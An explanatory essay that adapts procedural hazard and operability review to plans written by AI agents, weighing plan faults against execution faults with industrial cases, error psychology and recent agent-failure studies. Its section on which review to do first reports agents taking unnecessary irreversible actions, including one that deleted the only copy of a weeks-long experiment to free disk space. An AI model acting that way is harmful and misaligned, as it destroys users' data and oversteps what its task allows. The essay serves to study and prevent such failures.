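# Flawed plans and faulty execution in procedural hazard review

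## What a procedural hazard review looks for and what it assumes

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a small team goes through the design of an industrial plant piece by piece, asking how each piece could depart from what the designers intended and what would follow. The method dates from the 1960s, and engineers use it across the chemical and oil industries. A procedural HAZOP applies the same questions to written instructions, such as a start-up or shutdown procedure. For each step, the team asks what happens if an operator leaves it out or does it wrongly.

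A plan here is any ordered set of steps meant to reach a goal, and an operating procedure is a plan that other people carry out. An execution fault is a departure from a sound plan in carrying it out. A plan fault is a defect in the plan itself, so that following it exactly fails or does harm. Procedural HAZOP deals mostly with execution faults, which makes sense in a refinery. This focus makes less sense when an artificial intelligence (AI) system has written the plan, because the plan may be wrong, incomplete or aimed at a slightly different goal from the one its user had in mind, and following it exactly can then cause harm.

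### How a HAZOP works

The *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), which the New South Wales Department of Planning in Australia wrote for developers of hazardous plants, define a deviation as a departure from the design and operating intention. A guide word is a short prompt, such as "no", "more" or "reverse", that helps a team think of deviations. For example, combining "more" with "flow" gives the team a specific deviation to discuss, "more flow".

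The team normally has five to eight members, including an independent chair who leads it, the engineers who designed the plant, and the person who will run it. The designer explains what a section of pipe is for and how it should behave. The chair then takes the group through the guide words one at a time. For each deviation that could really happen, the team works out the causes and consequences, looks at the existing safeguards, and decides whether the plant needs anything more. The purpose of the meeting is to find problems, so if a solution isn't obvious, the team assigns the problem to someone to work on outside the meeting and moves on.

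The guidelines include an example of an imaginary refinery that recovers kerosene from waste solvent. The team considers "high flow" in the feed line to the distillation column, which a faulty flow controller could cause. The liquid in the column would then rise and cool until the column stopped working. The team finds no existing safeguard, so it recommends a separate high-flow alarm and assigns this to the instrument engineer.

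All of this depends on the intention, because the team looks for deviations from it. The team learns the intention from the designer and the drawings. The New South Wales Department of Planning accordingly puts accurate, up-to-date information first among the things that make a HAZOP effective. A team working this way can discover that a design lacks an alarm, but it is much less likely to discover that the designer was trying to build the wrong thing.

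### From equipment to written steps

Accounts of the method's origin differ a little. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, trace HAZOP to work at the British chemical company ICI in 1963 and treat its use on complex operations as a later extension. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *How to Efficiently Perform the Hazard Evaluation (PHA) Required for Non-Routine Modes*, call the procedural version the oldest form. They say ICI's engineers began by asking what would happen if someone skipped a step or did it wrong, and later broke those two questions down into a longer list of guide words. The procedural form is now established practice, and the revised international standard, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)*, includes a case study of a procedural HAZOP.

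The argument for reviewing procedures separately is that a disproportionate share of major accidents happen during non-routine work. Bridges and Clark list 47 major accidents at processing plants between 1987 and 2010, and count 31 of them during start-up, shutdown, maintenance and other non-routine work. A continuous plant typically spends 5% of the year or less in those states. By these figures, a major accident is nearly 40 times as likely in an hour of non-routine work as in an hour of normal running (Bridges and Clark say 30 to 50 times). This estimate is rough. They call their list a random selection without explaining how they drew it, it includes some batch plants, and both work for a consultancy that trains people to lead these reviews. But they also cite a non-routine share of 60% to 75% for the years 1970 to 1989, so the general pattern is probably real. A plausible explanation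 is that during start-up and maintenance, operators rely on written instructions they seldom use, often with some of the automatic protections switched off.

To review a procedure, Haugen and Rausand break it into steps, define the intention of each step, establish the boundary conditions, and apply the guide words to both. Bridges and Clark add practical rules. The team writes down what it assumes about the state of the plant at the start of step 1. It splits any written step that contains three or five actions. It skips steps that begin with "check" or "verify", because these will come up anyway as safeguards against errors in other steps. Two operators should attend, one senior and one junior. When someone gives "operator error" as a cause, the team must keep looking until it finds a reason for the error, such as badly labelled valves or an operator doing two jobs at once.

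The findings go into a worksheet with columns for deviations, causes, consequences, safeguards and recommendations. Bridges and Clark offer two sets of guide words for filling it in, one a condensed version of the other.

| Two-word set | Seven-to-eight-word set | What the team imagines |
|---|---|---|
| Step not performed | Missing (optional) | The written procedure lacks a step or precaution that belongs before this one |
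| Step not performed | Skip | The operator does not do the step |
| Step not performed | Part of | The operator does only some of it, such as opening two valves out of three |
| Step performed wrong | More | The operator does too much, or goes too fast |
| Step performed wrong | Less | The operator does too little, or goes too slowly |
| Step performed wrong | Out of sequence | The operator does the step too early |
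| Step performed wrong | As well as | The operator does the step correctly, and something else happens too |
| Step performed wrong | Other than, or reverse | The operator uses the wrong device or material, or works the right device the wrong way |

The longer set has seven words, or eight with "missing". Bridges and Clark reserve the longer set for procedures where an error could be catastrophic, and use the two-word set for tasks with lower stakes. For most procedures, they think it is enough to read the whole text and ask which mistakes would lead to serious harm.

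Applying all seven words takes time. After an accident in 1989 killed 24 people at the Phillips polyethylene works in Pasadena, Texas, a team reviewing one of the rebuilt plants applied them to about 700 steps. The meetings took two and a half 40-hour weeks, or between eight and nine minutes a step. The team's proposals included larger relief valves and new interlocks (devices that physically or electronically block an unsafe action). Bridges and Clark estimate that the two-word set would have cut the meetings to under two weeks with little or no loss of thoroughness.

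### The assumption that the procedure is right

For seven of the eight guide words, reviewers assume the written step is correct and consider how the operator might deviate from it. Bridges and Clark write that the purpose of the exercise is "not to ensure the procedures are accurate and acceptable" but to evaluate the accidents that could happen if people don't follow them.

They have a good reason, because tired or hurried people make mistakes even when the procedure is excellent. By their figures, a worker in the chemical industry has a chance above 1 in 100 of making a mistake when following a procedure. During non-routine work, when workers are tired, out of practice and under pressure to restart, the chance can reach 1 in 10 for each task of up to ten steps. At those rates, a plant needs safeguards against errors however good its documents are.

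Bridges and Clark leave checking the documents to job safety analysis and other traditional reviews of procedures, and note that US workplace safety rules require employers to have accurate procedures. They also advise the leader to start by asking whether the procedures are ready for a hazard review, and to have them rewritten first if they fall below a certain level of accuracy. The hazard review therefore assumes that an earlier process has got the plan right, and examines what happens when people fail to carry it out. The problem is that the review runs just as smoothly if the earlier process never took place.

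The division was never strict, though. In the early 1990s practitioners added an optional question about whether the procedure lacked any steps, and this became the guide word "missing". In the two-word set, Bridges and Clark's reasons for "step not performed" also include the possibility that the procedure left out a vital step. Haugen and Rausand go further with an alternative list, adapted from B. Kirwan, in which reviewers use several of the guide words to question the text itself.

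### An example from an alkylation unit

Bridges and Clark reproduce a worksheet that shows how reviewers can find plan faults even when they aren't mainly looking for them. The worksheet is for an alkylation unit, the part of a refinery that uses an acid catalyst to join small hydrocarbon molecules into ingredients for petrol. The reaction gives off heat, which cooling water carries away. The procedure under review covers what operators should do when the cooling water fails.

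Step 2 is to "block in" the feed of olefins (the reactive hydrocarbons) to each of two reactors at the flow control valves. To block in a line is to isolate it by closing valves. Step 3 is to shut down the charge pump that supplies the olefins. The team applied the two-word set to Step 2.

The team found three causes under "step not performed." The first is an ordinary execution fault in which the control room and the field operator misunderstand each other and one reactor keeps receiving feed. A control valve that sticks or leaks has the same effect. With the cooling already gone, the reaction could run away and the pressure could rise. As safeguards, the team listed high-temperature and high-pressure alarms, flow and level instruments, and the chance that the field operator would hear liquid still moving through the valve. It recommended nothing further.

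The second cause is an open bypass, which has the same consequences. A bypass line runs around each control valve, and olefin still gets through if the bypass is open. The written procedure doesn't tell the operator to check it. The team noted that operators are trained always to check bypasses, and that the flow instrument would probably not detect a small leak. The team again made no recommendation.

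The third concerns wording. If the procedure says "block in" instead of "close," the control room operator may not command the automatic valve to close. At restart the valve could then open fully and send too much feed into the reactor. Training covers this too, but here the team recommended rules for procedure writing, including common terminology.

The team next considered "step performed wrong". An operator might close the valves on both sides of the control valve, trapping liquid that expands as it warms and damages the valve. Or an operator might close the feed valves while the charge pump is still running. The pump would then push against a closed line, which can wreck its seal and start a small fire. According to the worksheet, the main cause of this second error is the order of the written steps. The pump should stop first, so the team recommended moving Step 3 ahead of Step 2.

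Three of the five causes lie at least partly in the written procedure. The most instructive is the wrong order, which is listed under "step performed wrong" because the worksheet had no better category for it. An operator who closes the valves and then stops the pump has done exactly what the procedure says. The team also noted that operators typically corrected the order in practice by doing Step 3 first, so a newcomer who followed the procedure exactly would have been worse off than they were.

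The guide word made the team consider what could go wrong at Step 2, but it could not supply the right order. Someone in the room had to know already that the pump should stop before the valves close.

A second case from Bridges and Clark supports the same conclusion. After several accidents and near misses, a company had rewritten its procedures in detail and brought in training experts. One new procedure covered switching between two systems that feed catalyst to a reactor. The review team found that it left out two steps, closing a drain valve and later verifying that it was closed. Classroom training didn't mention the valve, and training in the field didn't always cover it. The senior operators on the team began to see that a beginner might hear fluid rushing backwards out of the reactor and not recognise the sound as abnormal. The team recommended correcting the procedure, and the company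 eventually fitted a larger relief valve.

Bridges and Clark picked both cases to show the method working. The cases establish that a procedural HAZOP can catch plan faults when experienced operators take part, but not how many it misses, because nobody counted the faults that remained in either procedure afterwards.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Psychologists who study human error draw a similar line between planning and doing. In *Errors in Human Performance*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, Norman (1980) put the line at the moment when a person forms an intention. He classed errors up to and including that moment as mistakes, and errors in carrying out the intention as slips.

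In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents, most of them from other people's collections. One example is a driver who means to go to the fish store, takes the familiar road, and arrives home without any fish. For that study, Norman took intentions "as given" and left out bad decisions and faulty problem-solving. Procedural HAZOP makes the same simplification by starting from the written step. Norman's boundary is not always clear. He counts typing text into an editor that is waiting for commands as a slip, although the person misread the situation before acting.

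James Reason, a British psychologist, added a third term, "lapse", for a failure of memory. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, he doesn't count involuntary actions as errors because they have no intention behind them. If an intended action didn't go as planned, the error is a slip or a lapse. If it did go as planned and the result was still wrong, the error is probably a mistake, meaning that the plan was inadequate. In his medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams for 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease has made a mistake, however carefully she does the arithmetic.

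Mistakes are also harder to find. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*, retells the incident that started Reason's research, in which he spooned cat food into a teapot. That error was easy to recognize. A mistake, according to a passage Darby quotes, can go unnoticed for long periods, and people may argue about it even after someone has pointed it out, because the ideal plan isn't always obvious. Reviewers of plans have the same difficulty, because they can spot an execution fault by comparing the action with the written step, but need something other than the plan itself to spot a fault in the plan.

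Reason's "mistake" and the term "plan fault" are easy to confuse, but they differ when one person writes the plan and another carries it out. In one of Reason's examples of a mistake, a family doctor sees a feverish child during a flu epidemic, assumes flu, and misses meningitis. The doctor both made the faulty plan and followed it. The workers on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform that exploded in July 1988, had someone else's plan to follow. As Reason recounts in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, the emergency procedure required them to gather in the galley, near the top of the platform. The galley was directly in the path of a fireball that erupted over an hour after the first explosion, and most of those who obeyed died. Some divers disobeyed, climbed down, and reached a rescue boat.

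Reason calls the first group's behaviour mistaken compliance and the second group's correct violation. The defect was in the procedure, which the workers in the galley had not devised and which they followed without making a slip or forgetting anything. Training them to follow it more faithfully would have made things worse.

The opposite confusion is also possible. Suppose the field operator at the alkylation unit closes both valves around the control valve because he believes that two closed valves are safer than one. In Reason's terms he has made a mistake, because he did what he intended but his idea was wrong. But Step 2 didn't ask for it, so a reviewer should record an execution fault. To classify an event, the reviewer should ask whether someone who followed the written plan exactly would have come to harm. The operator's reasoning is a separate question, which matters more for choosing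 a remedy.

### Planner, reviewer and executor

Three roles distinguish these cases. The planner writes the plan, the reviewer approves it or sends it back, and the executor carries it out. At the alkylation unit, the planner was whoever wrote the procedure, the reviewer was the HAZOP team, and the executors were the operators. Norman's driver was both planner and executor, and had no reviewer. One person can also hold two roles in a formal review. Haugen and Rausand list the participant who defends "my design" or "my procedure" among the pitfalls of HAZOP, and they want a team leader with no responsibility for the process under study.

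An AI model can fill any of these roles. Commonly, the model is an agent, which is a language model that software connects to tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. The model chooses an action, the software performs it and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Often the same model is both planner and executor, and a person is the reviewer.

An agent's plan is usually a numbered list in ordinary language, from a few lines to several pages long, sometimes with the exact commands the agent intends to run. Some agents show the list and wait for approval. Others use it as a to-do list and rewrite it as results come in, and some act without writing down a plan. A reviewer can treat a written plan much like an operating procedure. Bridges and Clark say their techniques work on any procedure, even a computer program.

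Suppose an office manager asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive. The agent proposes to list the files by date, delete everything that nobody has opened for three years, empty the recycle bin, and email the staff that the job is done. Among the ordinary guide words, "more" suggests that the agent might delete newer files as well, and "other than" suggests that it might be working on the wrong drive. But the agent could avoid all such errors and still destroy signed contracts that the firm has to keep for seven years, because people rarely open a contract until there is a dispute. "Missing" might lead the manager to ask for a backup first, but only if the manager thinks of backups.

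The refinery team included, or could consult, operators who had run the procedure and knew that the pump step was in the wrong place. This manager has no such help. An agent often writes its plan for a single occasion and starts on it within minutes, so nobody has tried the plan and no earlier review has checked it for accuracy. The manager also cannot count on an experienced crew to quietly do Step 3 first.

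## Deciding whether the plan or its execution needs more scrutiny

Bridges and Clark require a plant's procedures to be more than 80% accurate before a full hazard review. If the procedures meet this standard and are also up to date, complete, clear and in use, the team should review every mode of operation, including start-up and maintenance. If they fall short, the team should review only normal running until the company has rewritten them. The team can add a general prompt such as "deviations during online maintenance", but Bridges and Clark expect this to find only about 10% of the possible accidents in non-routine work.

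They also say that a procedure needs to be at least 95% accurate before it helps to reduce human error, and that workers tend to compensate for the remaining 5%.

Both figures are rules of thumb. The 80% threshold comes from a training course that their own firm ran in 2003, and they don't explain how to measure accuracy. If it means the share of steps that are correct, a 20-step procedure with three wrong steps is good enough to review, and one with a single wrong step is good enough to use. Using a procedure with a wrong step only makes sense if the people carrying it out know enough to correct it, as the operators at the alkylation unit did when they stopped the pump first. Without such people, 95% is a poor score. If each of 20 steps has an independent 95% chance of being right, an executor that follows the plan to the letter will reach a wrong step 64% of the time.

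### What a plant procedure has that a one-off plan lacks

People come to trust a plant procedure gradually. People who know the equipment write it, and then someone walks through it on site with the operators, comparing each step with the real valves and gauges. Bridges and Clark treat this walk-through as optional preparation for a hazard review, but only because the company should already have done it when validating the first draft. Crews then use the procedure repeatedly, and the company revises it when they find errors. This process works least well for the riskiest procedures, those for start-up and shutdown, because operators seldom use them and many companies don't update them regularly.

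An agent's plan for a single job has none of this history. The model that wrote it may have learned a lot about shared drives in general, but it won't have the rule that this firm must keep its contracts for seven years unless someone has supplied it or the agent has found it in a file. The walk-through is the easiest of these checks to supply. The office manager could let the agent read the folders, but not change them, before it writes the plan.

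### How often industrial procedures are wrong

Bridges and Clark say that problems with the accuracy and clarity of procedures are the most cited root cause of accidents. If that is right, the written plan deserves attention even in a well-run plant. But they give no percentage and no source for the ranking, and they count unclear wording together with wrong content. Their list of 47 accidents shows what the plant was doing at the time, but not whether the procedure was at fault. The ranking is a reason to take plan faults seriously, but it isn't enough to estimate how common they are.

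Their individual cases are more informative. At an ammonia plant in the Gulf region, a review team found that the start-up procedure for some high-pressure pumps didn't say enough about how fast to raise the temperature. Heating too quickly could have damaged the vessels' steel lining and eventually made a vessel fail. An operator who followed every written step could still have caused this damage.

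The closest parallel to an AI plan is the set of procedure changes made before the Deepwater Horizon blowout of April 2010. BP had rules for changing procedures, but its workers didn't follow them consistently. According to the presidential commission, the well team appeared to have made changes ad hoc, without formal risk analysis or review by experts inside the company, and this appeared to be a key cause of the blowout. The team was in effect writing new plans for a single occasion, and no one reviewed them before they were carried out.

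### Where AI agents first go wrong

The evidence on AI agents is better because the software around an agent records its trajectory, the full sequence of its thoughts, actions and results. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 trajectories from three benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The agent worked at a computer terminal in 1,851 of them, repaired software in 565, and analysed biological data in 102. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each trajectory, and a third settled disagreements. A decision counted as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from any route to a solution.

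Counting every mistake overstates the role of execution because many action errors are consequences of earlier mistakes. Of 6,967 mistakes in the software and terminal runs, 45.1% were action errors, such as invalid commands or repeated attempts at something that had already failed, and 24.0% were planning errors. But only 35% of the action errors were original faults, compared with 46% of the planning errors and 69% of the reasoning errors, such as false assumptions about how a program works. In the 1,122 runs with an identifiable first mistake, that mistake was one of reasoning or planning 46% of the time and one of action 24% of the time.

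Rahman and colleagues conclude that failures start in reasoning and planning and that action errors are mostly symptoms. This is a little too strong. Their percentages work out to about 1,290 original errors in planning and reasoning combined and about 1,100 in action, so action is still the largest single source of original errors.

The classification also has weaknesses. People located the mistakes, but a model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) sorted them into types and decided which were original. A second model agreed with it reasonably well on the broad types but poorly on the finer ones. The 46% excludes another 588 runs, about 43% of all failures, because they had no single decisive mistake. And 343 runs contained a first mistake but still succeeded. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about another collection of failed runs, noting that capable agents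 often repair their early errors, so labelling the first error can exaggerate minor ones. Many of the agents also ran on models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.

A bigger difficulty for plan reviewers is that these categories don't match the division between plan faults and execution faults. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) comes closer, defining a sub-plan error as breaking a correctly understood goal into wrong, missing or badly ordered steps, and an action-level error as choosing the wrong concrete action under a sound plan. Rahman and colleagues count a wider group of planning errors, including drifting off the task and acting with no plan at all, two problems that nobody could find by reading a plan beforehand.

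A reviewer who reads the plan in advance could probably prevent well below 46% of failures, because the first mistake often comes partway through a run. In the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues published as a benchmark, the median first mistake came at step 14 in software repair and step 7 at the terminal, and the median run lasted 23 or 24 steps. If an agent misdiagnoses a bug at step 14, it has made a reasoning error, but its initial plan may have said only "find the cause and fix it", which was fine.

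Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and traced where each fault entered. They traced 13 faults to setting the task's scope, 24 to planning and 34 to execution. The other 24 arose when agents read results, checked work, recovered from errors or finished. In this sample, scope and planning together account for slightly more faults than execution, but the sample is small and a Claude model made all the annotations.

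Whether a failure counts as a planning fault or an execution fault can depend on how the plan is defined. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was, download it, and start a server. Instead of looking for Turner in the staff directory, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. They trace the failure to deliberation, because the agent chose badly. But the plan "ask, download, start" would have been sound, and a reviewer who had approved it would call the renaming an execution fault.

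They also found that in 56 of the 95 runs, the fault lay in a plan or policy, so restoring the agent to an earlier state would have repeated the fault. In 35, restoring the agent would have been enough. In 72% of the failed runs, there was evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Since they looked only at failures, they would have missed runs in which an agent noticed the evidence and recovered. Still, a reviewer shouldn't assume that an agent will correct a faulty plan as the refinery crew did.

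Some faults in a plan arise before the agent writes it. *PIVOT* (2026), which tests a method for repairing agents' plans, reports that errors appear when the agent assembles the plan but become irrecoverable several steps earlier. One likely reason is that the agent failed to look something up. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, examined 142 failed runs on tasks such as changing airline bookings and managing medical records. For each of three models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3), between 27% and 30% of the failures began when the agent didn't gather information the task required. Those models are now old, so the percentages are unlikely to hold today, but the office manager's agent could make the same error by never opening the file on how long to keep contracts.

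### Agents that start with a good plan

A direct way to test execution separately from planning is to give an agent a plan that people have already checked. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) did this for 104 tasks on live websites in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*. They turned the essential stages of each task, which experts had marked, into plans of about three subgoals and corrected the wording by hand. GPT-5 nano completed only 38.5% of the plans and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%.

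The steps in the plans were simple, but the agents got the details wrong. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and about a third of its attempts to go directly to a web address led to pages that didn't exist. One agent that had to filter results by the safety department instead clicked a button labelled "Safety" and landed on a page about the company's safety practices.

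The study shows that a weak executor can fail even with a good plan. It doesn't show that execution is the main problem for agents in general, because it used small, cheap models, and much stronger ones are now available. The results also depend on a model's judgments, which matched people's on 82% of a sample of subgoals and 86% of a sample of final outcomes.

Aghzal and colleagues also let GPT-5 nano write its own plans. The plans it wrote in ordinary language left out only 4.2% of the steps in the human plans, but 29.4% of the model's steps matched nothing in them. When a plan failed, the agent got one chance to write another. The new plans looked less like the human ones, yet the agent completed more of their subgoals. The researchers attribute this to the agent having explored the website by then. This is some support for giving an agent the equivalent of a walk-through before it plans.

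Other work also points to execution. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that models would make mistakes over long tasks even with perfect plans and knowledge, and that researchers have sometimes blamed planning or reasoning for failures of execution. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) reports that replacing a general method of carrying out plans with methods suited to each type of plan raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, but only from 36% to 44% on a set of real software repairs. The relative importance of planning and execution evidently varies a lot with the kind of work.

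Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, had one model plan and another act in two kinds of puzzle: Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, and MiniGrid, where the player moves through small rooms with doors and keys. Both models reported what they saw. In 85.0% of the failed runs, they disagreed at least once about a relevant fact, a problem that isn't clearly a fault of either the plan or its execution. The actor departed from the planner's instructions in 31.1% of failed runs, and weak planning or execution ability showed up in only 8.4%. (A run could fall into several categories.) In one Sokoban puzzle, the actor misread a box's position as one column too far right. It pushed right twice instead of right and then up, which made the puzzle unsolvable.

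The 85.0% is weaker evidence than it looks, because even two copies of the same model, GPT-5.6-sol, disagreed at 41.6% of handoffs. A run could easily contain a disagreement unrelated to its failure. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues supplied the true facts from the game. With GPT-5.6-sol planning and the related model GPT-5.6-terra acting, success rose from 47.2% to 84.1%. This eliminated about 70% of the failures, although neither model had improved at planning or acting.

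*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reports a contrasting result. Even when its experiments made the state of the task explicit, agents still chose moves that looked good immediately and led to failure later. Both results can be true, since correct facts can prevent many failures without preventing those caused by short-sighted planning. The lesson for reviewers from Li and colleagues is to find out what situation the plan assumes. The plan is at fault if that assumption was false from the start, and the execution is at fault if the assumption was true but the executor misread the situation.

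### Working out the shares

Simple arithmetic helps to reconcile these results. Suppose a plan is sound with probability q, and the executor goes wrong at each of n steps with probability e. The executor gets through all the steps without error with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, so the job succeeds with probability q(1 − e)ⁿ. A proportion 1 − q of all attempts start from a faulty plan, so the share of failures due to plan faults is:

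(1 − q) / (1 − q(1 − e)ⁿ)

If a 20-step plan has a q of 0.8 and e is 0.01, the executor finishes without error 82% of the time, and the job succeeds 65% of the time. Faulty plans account for 20 of the 35 percentage points of failure, or about 58%. If e falls to 0.001, their share rises to 93%. The table gives the share for other values, again with 20 steps.

| Chance of error at each step (e) | Chance of no execution error | Plan faults' share of failures, q = 0.99 | q = 0.8 | q = 0.5 |
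|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% | 1% | 22% | 53% |
| 0.01 | 82% | 5% | 58% | 85% |
| 0.001 | 98% | 34% | 93% | 98% |

The lower two rows roughly match the range that Bridges and Clark give for plant workers. For a ten-step task, a 1 in 10 chance of error per task is about 0.01 per step, and 1 in 100 is about 0.001. A tired crew following a well-tested procedure, with a q of perhaps 0.99, is in the middle row of the third column. Plan faults cause about 5% of failures there, so procedural HAZOP suits that situation well.

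The web agents are at the other extreme. GPT-5 nano took about seven actions per human plan and completed 38.5% of the plans, which implies an e of roughly 0.13. If q had been 0.8, plan faults would have caused only about 29% of the failures.

The agents that Rahman and colleagues studied fall in between. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software repair and 5.3% of the time in terminal tasks. Using those rates as e, with 20 steps and a q of 0.8, plan faults would cause 35% and 27% of failures, respectively. But the plan caused some of the errors counted in those rates, so the true value of e is lower and plan faults' share of failures is higher. With the same q and number of steps, the two kinds of fault cause equal numbers of failures when e is about 0.014. Better execution raises the share caused by plan faults, but models that execute better probably also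 write better plans, which lowers it.

The formula makes several simplifying assumptions:

- A plan is either sound or faulty, and any error is fatal. In practice, the agents in Rahman and colleagues' study still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs with a first mistake.
- When the plan is faulty and the executor also errs, the formula blames the plan.
- The chance of error is the same at every step. In reality errors cluster: in software repair, a step was wrong 40.4% of the time if the one before it was wrong. The formula can tolerate this if e is the chance of a first error, but using the average error rate would exaggerate execution failures.
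- Execution errors don't depend on the plan. An unclear instruction such as "block in" can cause an execution error, so improving the plan may reduce both kinds.
- The value of q doesn't depend on length. A longer plan gives the executor more chances to err, but it also gives the planner more chances to write something wrong, so length may matter less than the formula implies.

The formula also leaves out second attempts. Suppose someone notices an execution failure, restores the starting state, and lets the agent retry the same plan once. With q = 0.8, e = 0.01 and 20 steps, execution failures fall from 18% of the attempts with sound plans to about 3%, if the second attempt is independent of the first. Plan faults then cause 88% of the remaining failures, up from 58%. Wang and colleagues found this difference between runs where restoring the agent would have helped and runs where it would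 have repeated the fault.

### Which to check first

An organisation that uses agents regularly can estimate e by giving the agent plans that experts have already checked and counting the errors, as Aghzal and colleagues did. It can estimate q by asking experts to judge a sample of the agent's own plans. Both estimates should come from the same kind of work as the plans under review, because results differed so much between the household and software tasks.

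The decision should also account for harm, because the formula counts only success and failure. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their trajectories, none of which was necessary for the task and 75% of which were irreversible. One agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The benchmark scored the run as solved. Many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, when the agent was short of space or other resources, so reading the original plan might not have revealed them. A job that can do permanent damage therefore needs scrutiny of its execution, even if most of its ordinary failures come from the plan.

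A team should review the plan first, whatever the estimates, because time spent on departures from a step is largely wasted if the step itself is wrong. The estimates are more useful for deciding how much time to spend on execution afterwards.

The office manager's plan has only four steps, so with an e of 0.01, the agent would make an execution error about 4% of the time. If the manager is less than 96% sure the plan is sound, the plan is the more likely source of failure. The manager has good reason to be less sure than that, because the agent may never have seen the rule about contracts.

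## Writing down what the plan must achieve and checking the plan against it

A HAZOP team looks for departures from an intention, so the departures it finds depend on where it gets the intention. In a procedural HAZOP, the intention usually comes from the written step. Step 2 of the agent's plan for the shared drive is to delete everything that nobody has opened for three years. If the office manager accepts that as the intention, the deviations to check for are deleting too much, too little, or from the wrong drive. Deleting a four-year-old contract follows the step exactly, so the manager won't see it as a deviation and will approve it.

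More guide words won't solve this, because the manager would apply them to the same faulty intention. The manager needs an external standard, which is a statement of the goal, limits and starting conditions written without reference to the plan.

### Writing the standard before reading the plan

A manager who has just read four sensible steps will probably describe the goal as clearing out old files, because that is what the steps do. Before reading them, the same manager might have written that staff need to be able to save their work. That goal allows plans that delete nothing, such as moving large videos to another disk. So the manager should write the standard before reading the plan, even if it takes only ten minutes. The standard has four parts.

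| Part of the standard | What the office manager might write |
|---|---|
| The goal, in the requester's terms | Staff can save their work to the shared drive again, with at least 200 GB free |
| Outcomes that must not occur | The firm loses a document it has to keep; staff lose work in progress |
| Things the agent must not touch | The payroll folder; any other drive |
| Facts about the starting state, with sources | 12 GB free (drive's status page, this morning); contracts kept for seven years (finance director); nightly backup includes this drive (nobody has checked) |

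The middle two rows require different work from the reviewer, though they look alike. The manager can enforce the ban on touching the payroll folder just by checking which folders the plan's commands affect, but ruling out the loss of a document requires working out what the plan would do to every document the firm must keep.

The sources in the last row show what is fact and what is assumption. Nobody has checked the backup, so the manager should find out whether it includes this drive before approving anything irreversible. If it doesn't, emptying the recycle bin will permanently delete the files.

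Step 2 fails this standard even if the agent carries it out perfectly, because it would delete unopened contracts between three and seven years old.

Writing a standard can't supply missing knowledge, so the manager must already know about the seven-year rule or know whom to ask. But the manager is more likely to recall the rule when asking "what must this firm never lose?" than when asking "is it all right to delete old files?" The manager can also put the first question to the finance director, who will never see the plan.

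The standard shouldn't prescribe a plan of its own. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) checked language models' plans against a specification of the task rather than a reference answer, because a task can have several correct plans. A manager who compares the agent's plan with a favourite method will reject good plans because they are unfamiliar.

### Which requirements models' plans break

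*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures planning separately from execution. The benchmark has 4,209 cases from 22 subject areas. In 1,109 of them, a model receives a request, instructions and a set of tools, and must write the whole plan, including every tool call, before acting. Another model judges the plan using a reference solution, and marks it correct only if it is logically sound, could be carried out, and fully meets the objectives.

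GPT-5 did best of the 12 models, with 74.5% of its plans correct. Gemini 3 Pro got 71.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 64.1%, and the older GPT-4o got 19.5%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better.

The kinds of error are more useful to a reviewer than the scores. Of GPT-5's plans, 16.4% broke an explicit instruction or constraint, 6.3% had faulty logic, such as a missing prerequisite or steps in an impossible order, and only 0.3% misread the goal. Broken constraints were the most common error for 11 of the 12 models. So telling the agent about the payroll folder isn't enough, and someone still has to check the plan against the list.

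The faulty plans were often nearly right. GPT-5's plans averaged 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every correct plan scored 1, the faulty ones averaged about 0.65, so a reviewer can't count on a faulty plan being obviously wrong.

Sun and colleagues also removed information that some tasks needed, so the right response was to decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, declining 65% of the time, followed by GPT-5 at 40% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at only 19%. In the remaining cases the models went ahead without the missing fact, so the reviewer has good reason to list the starting facts independently.

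The judging is a weak point because a model did it. The researchers also used Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, to expand many of the cases. But they ran 400 tasks in two simulated environments with three of the models, and the models carried out the tasks more successfully when they first refined their plans using the benchmark's criteria. The criteria therefore seem to measure something that affects results.

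### Starting from losses

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method used by safety engineers, starts much as the external standard does. Before any analysis starts, a system's stakeholders decide which losses they find unacceptable. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) recommends asking each stakeholder what they value and turning each answer into a loss, such as loss of life or loss of sensitive information.

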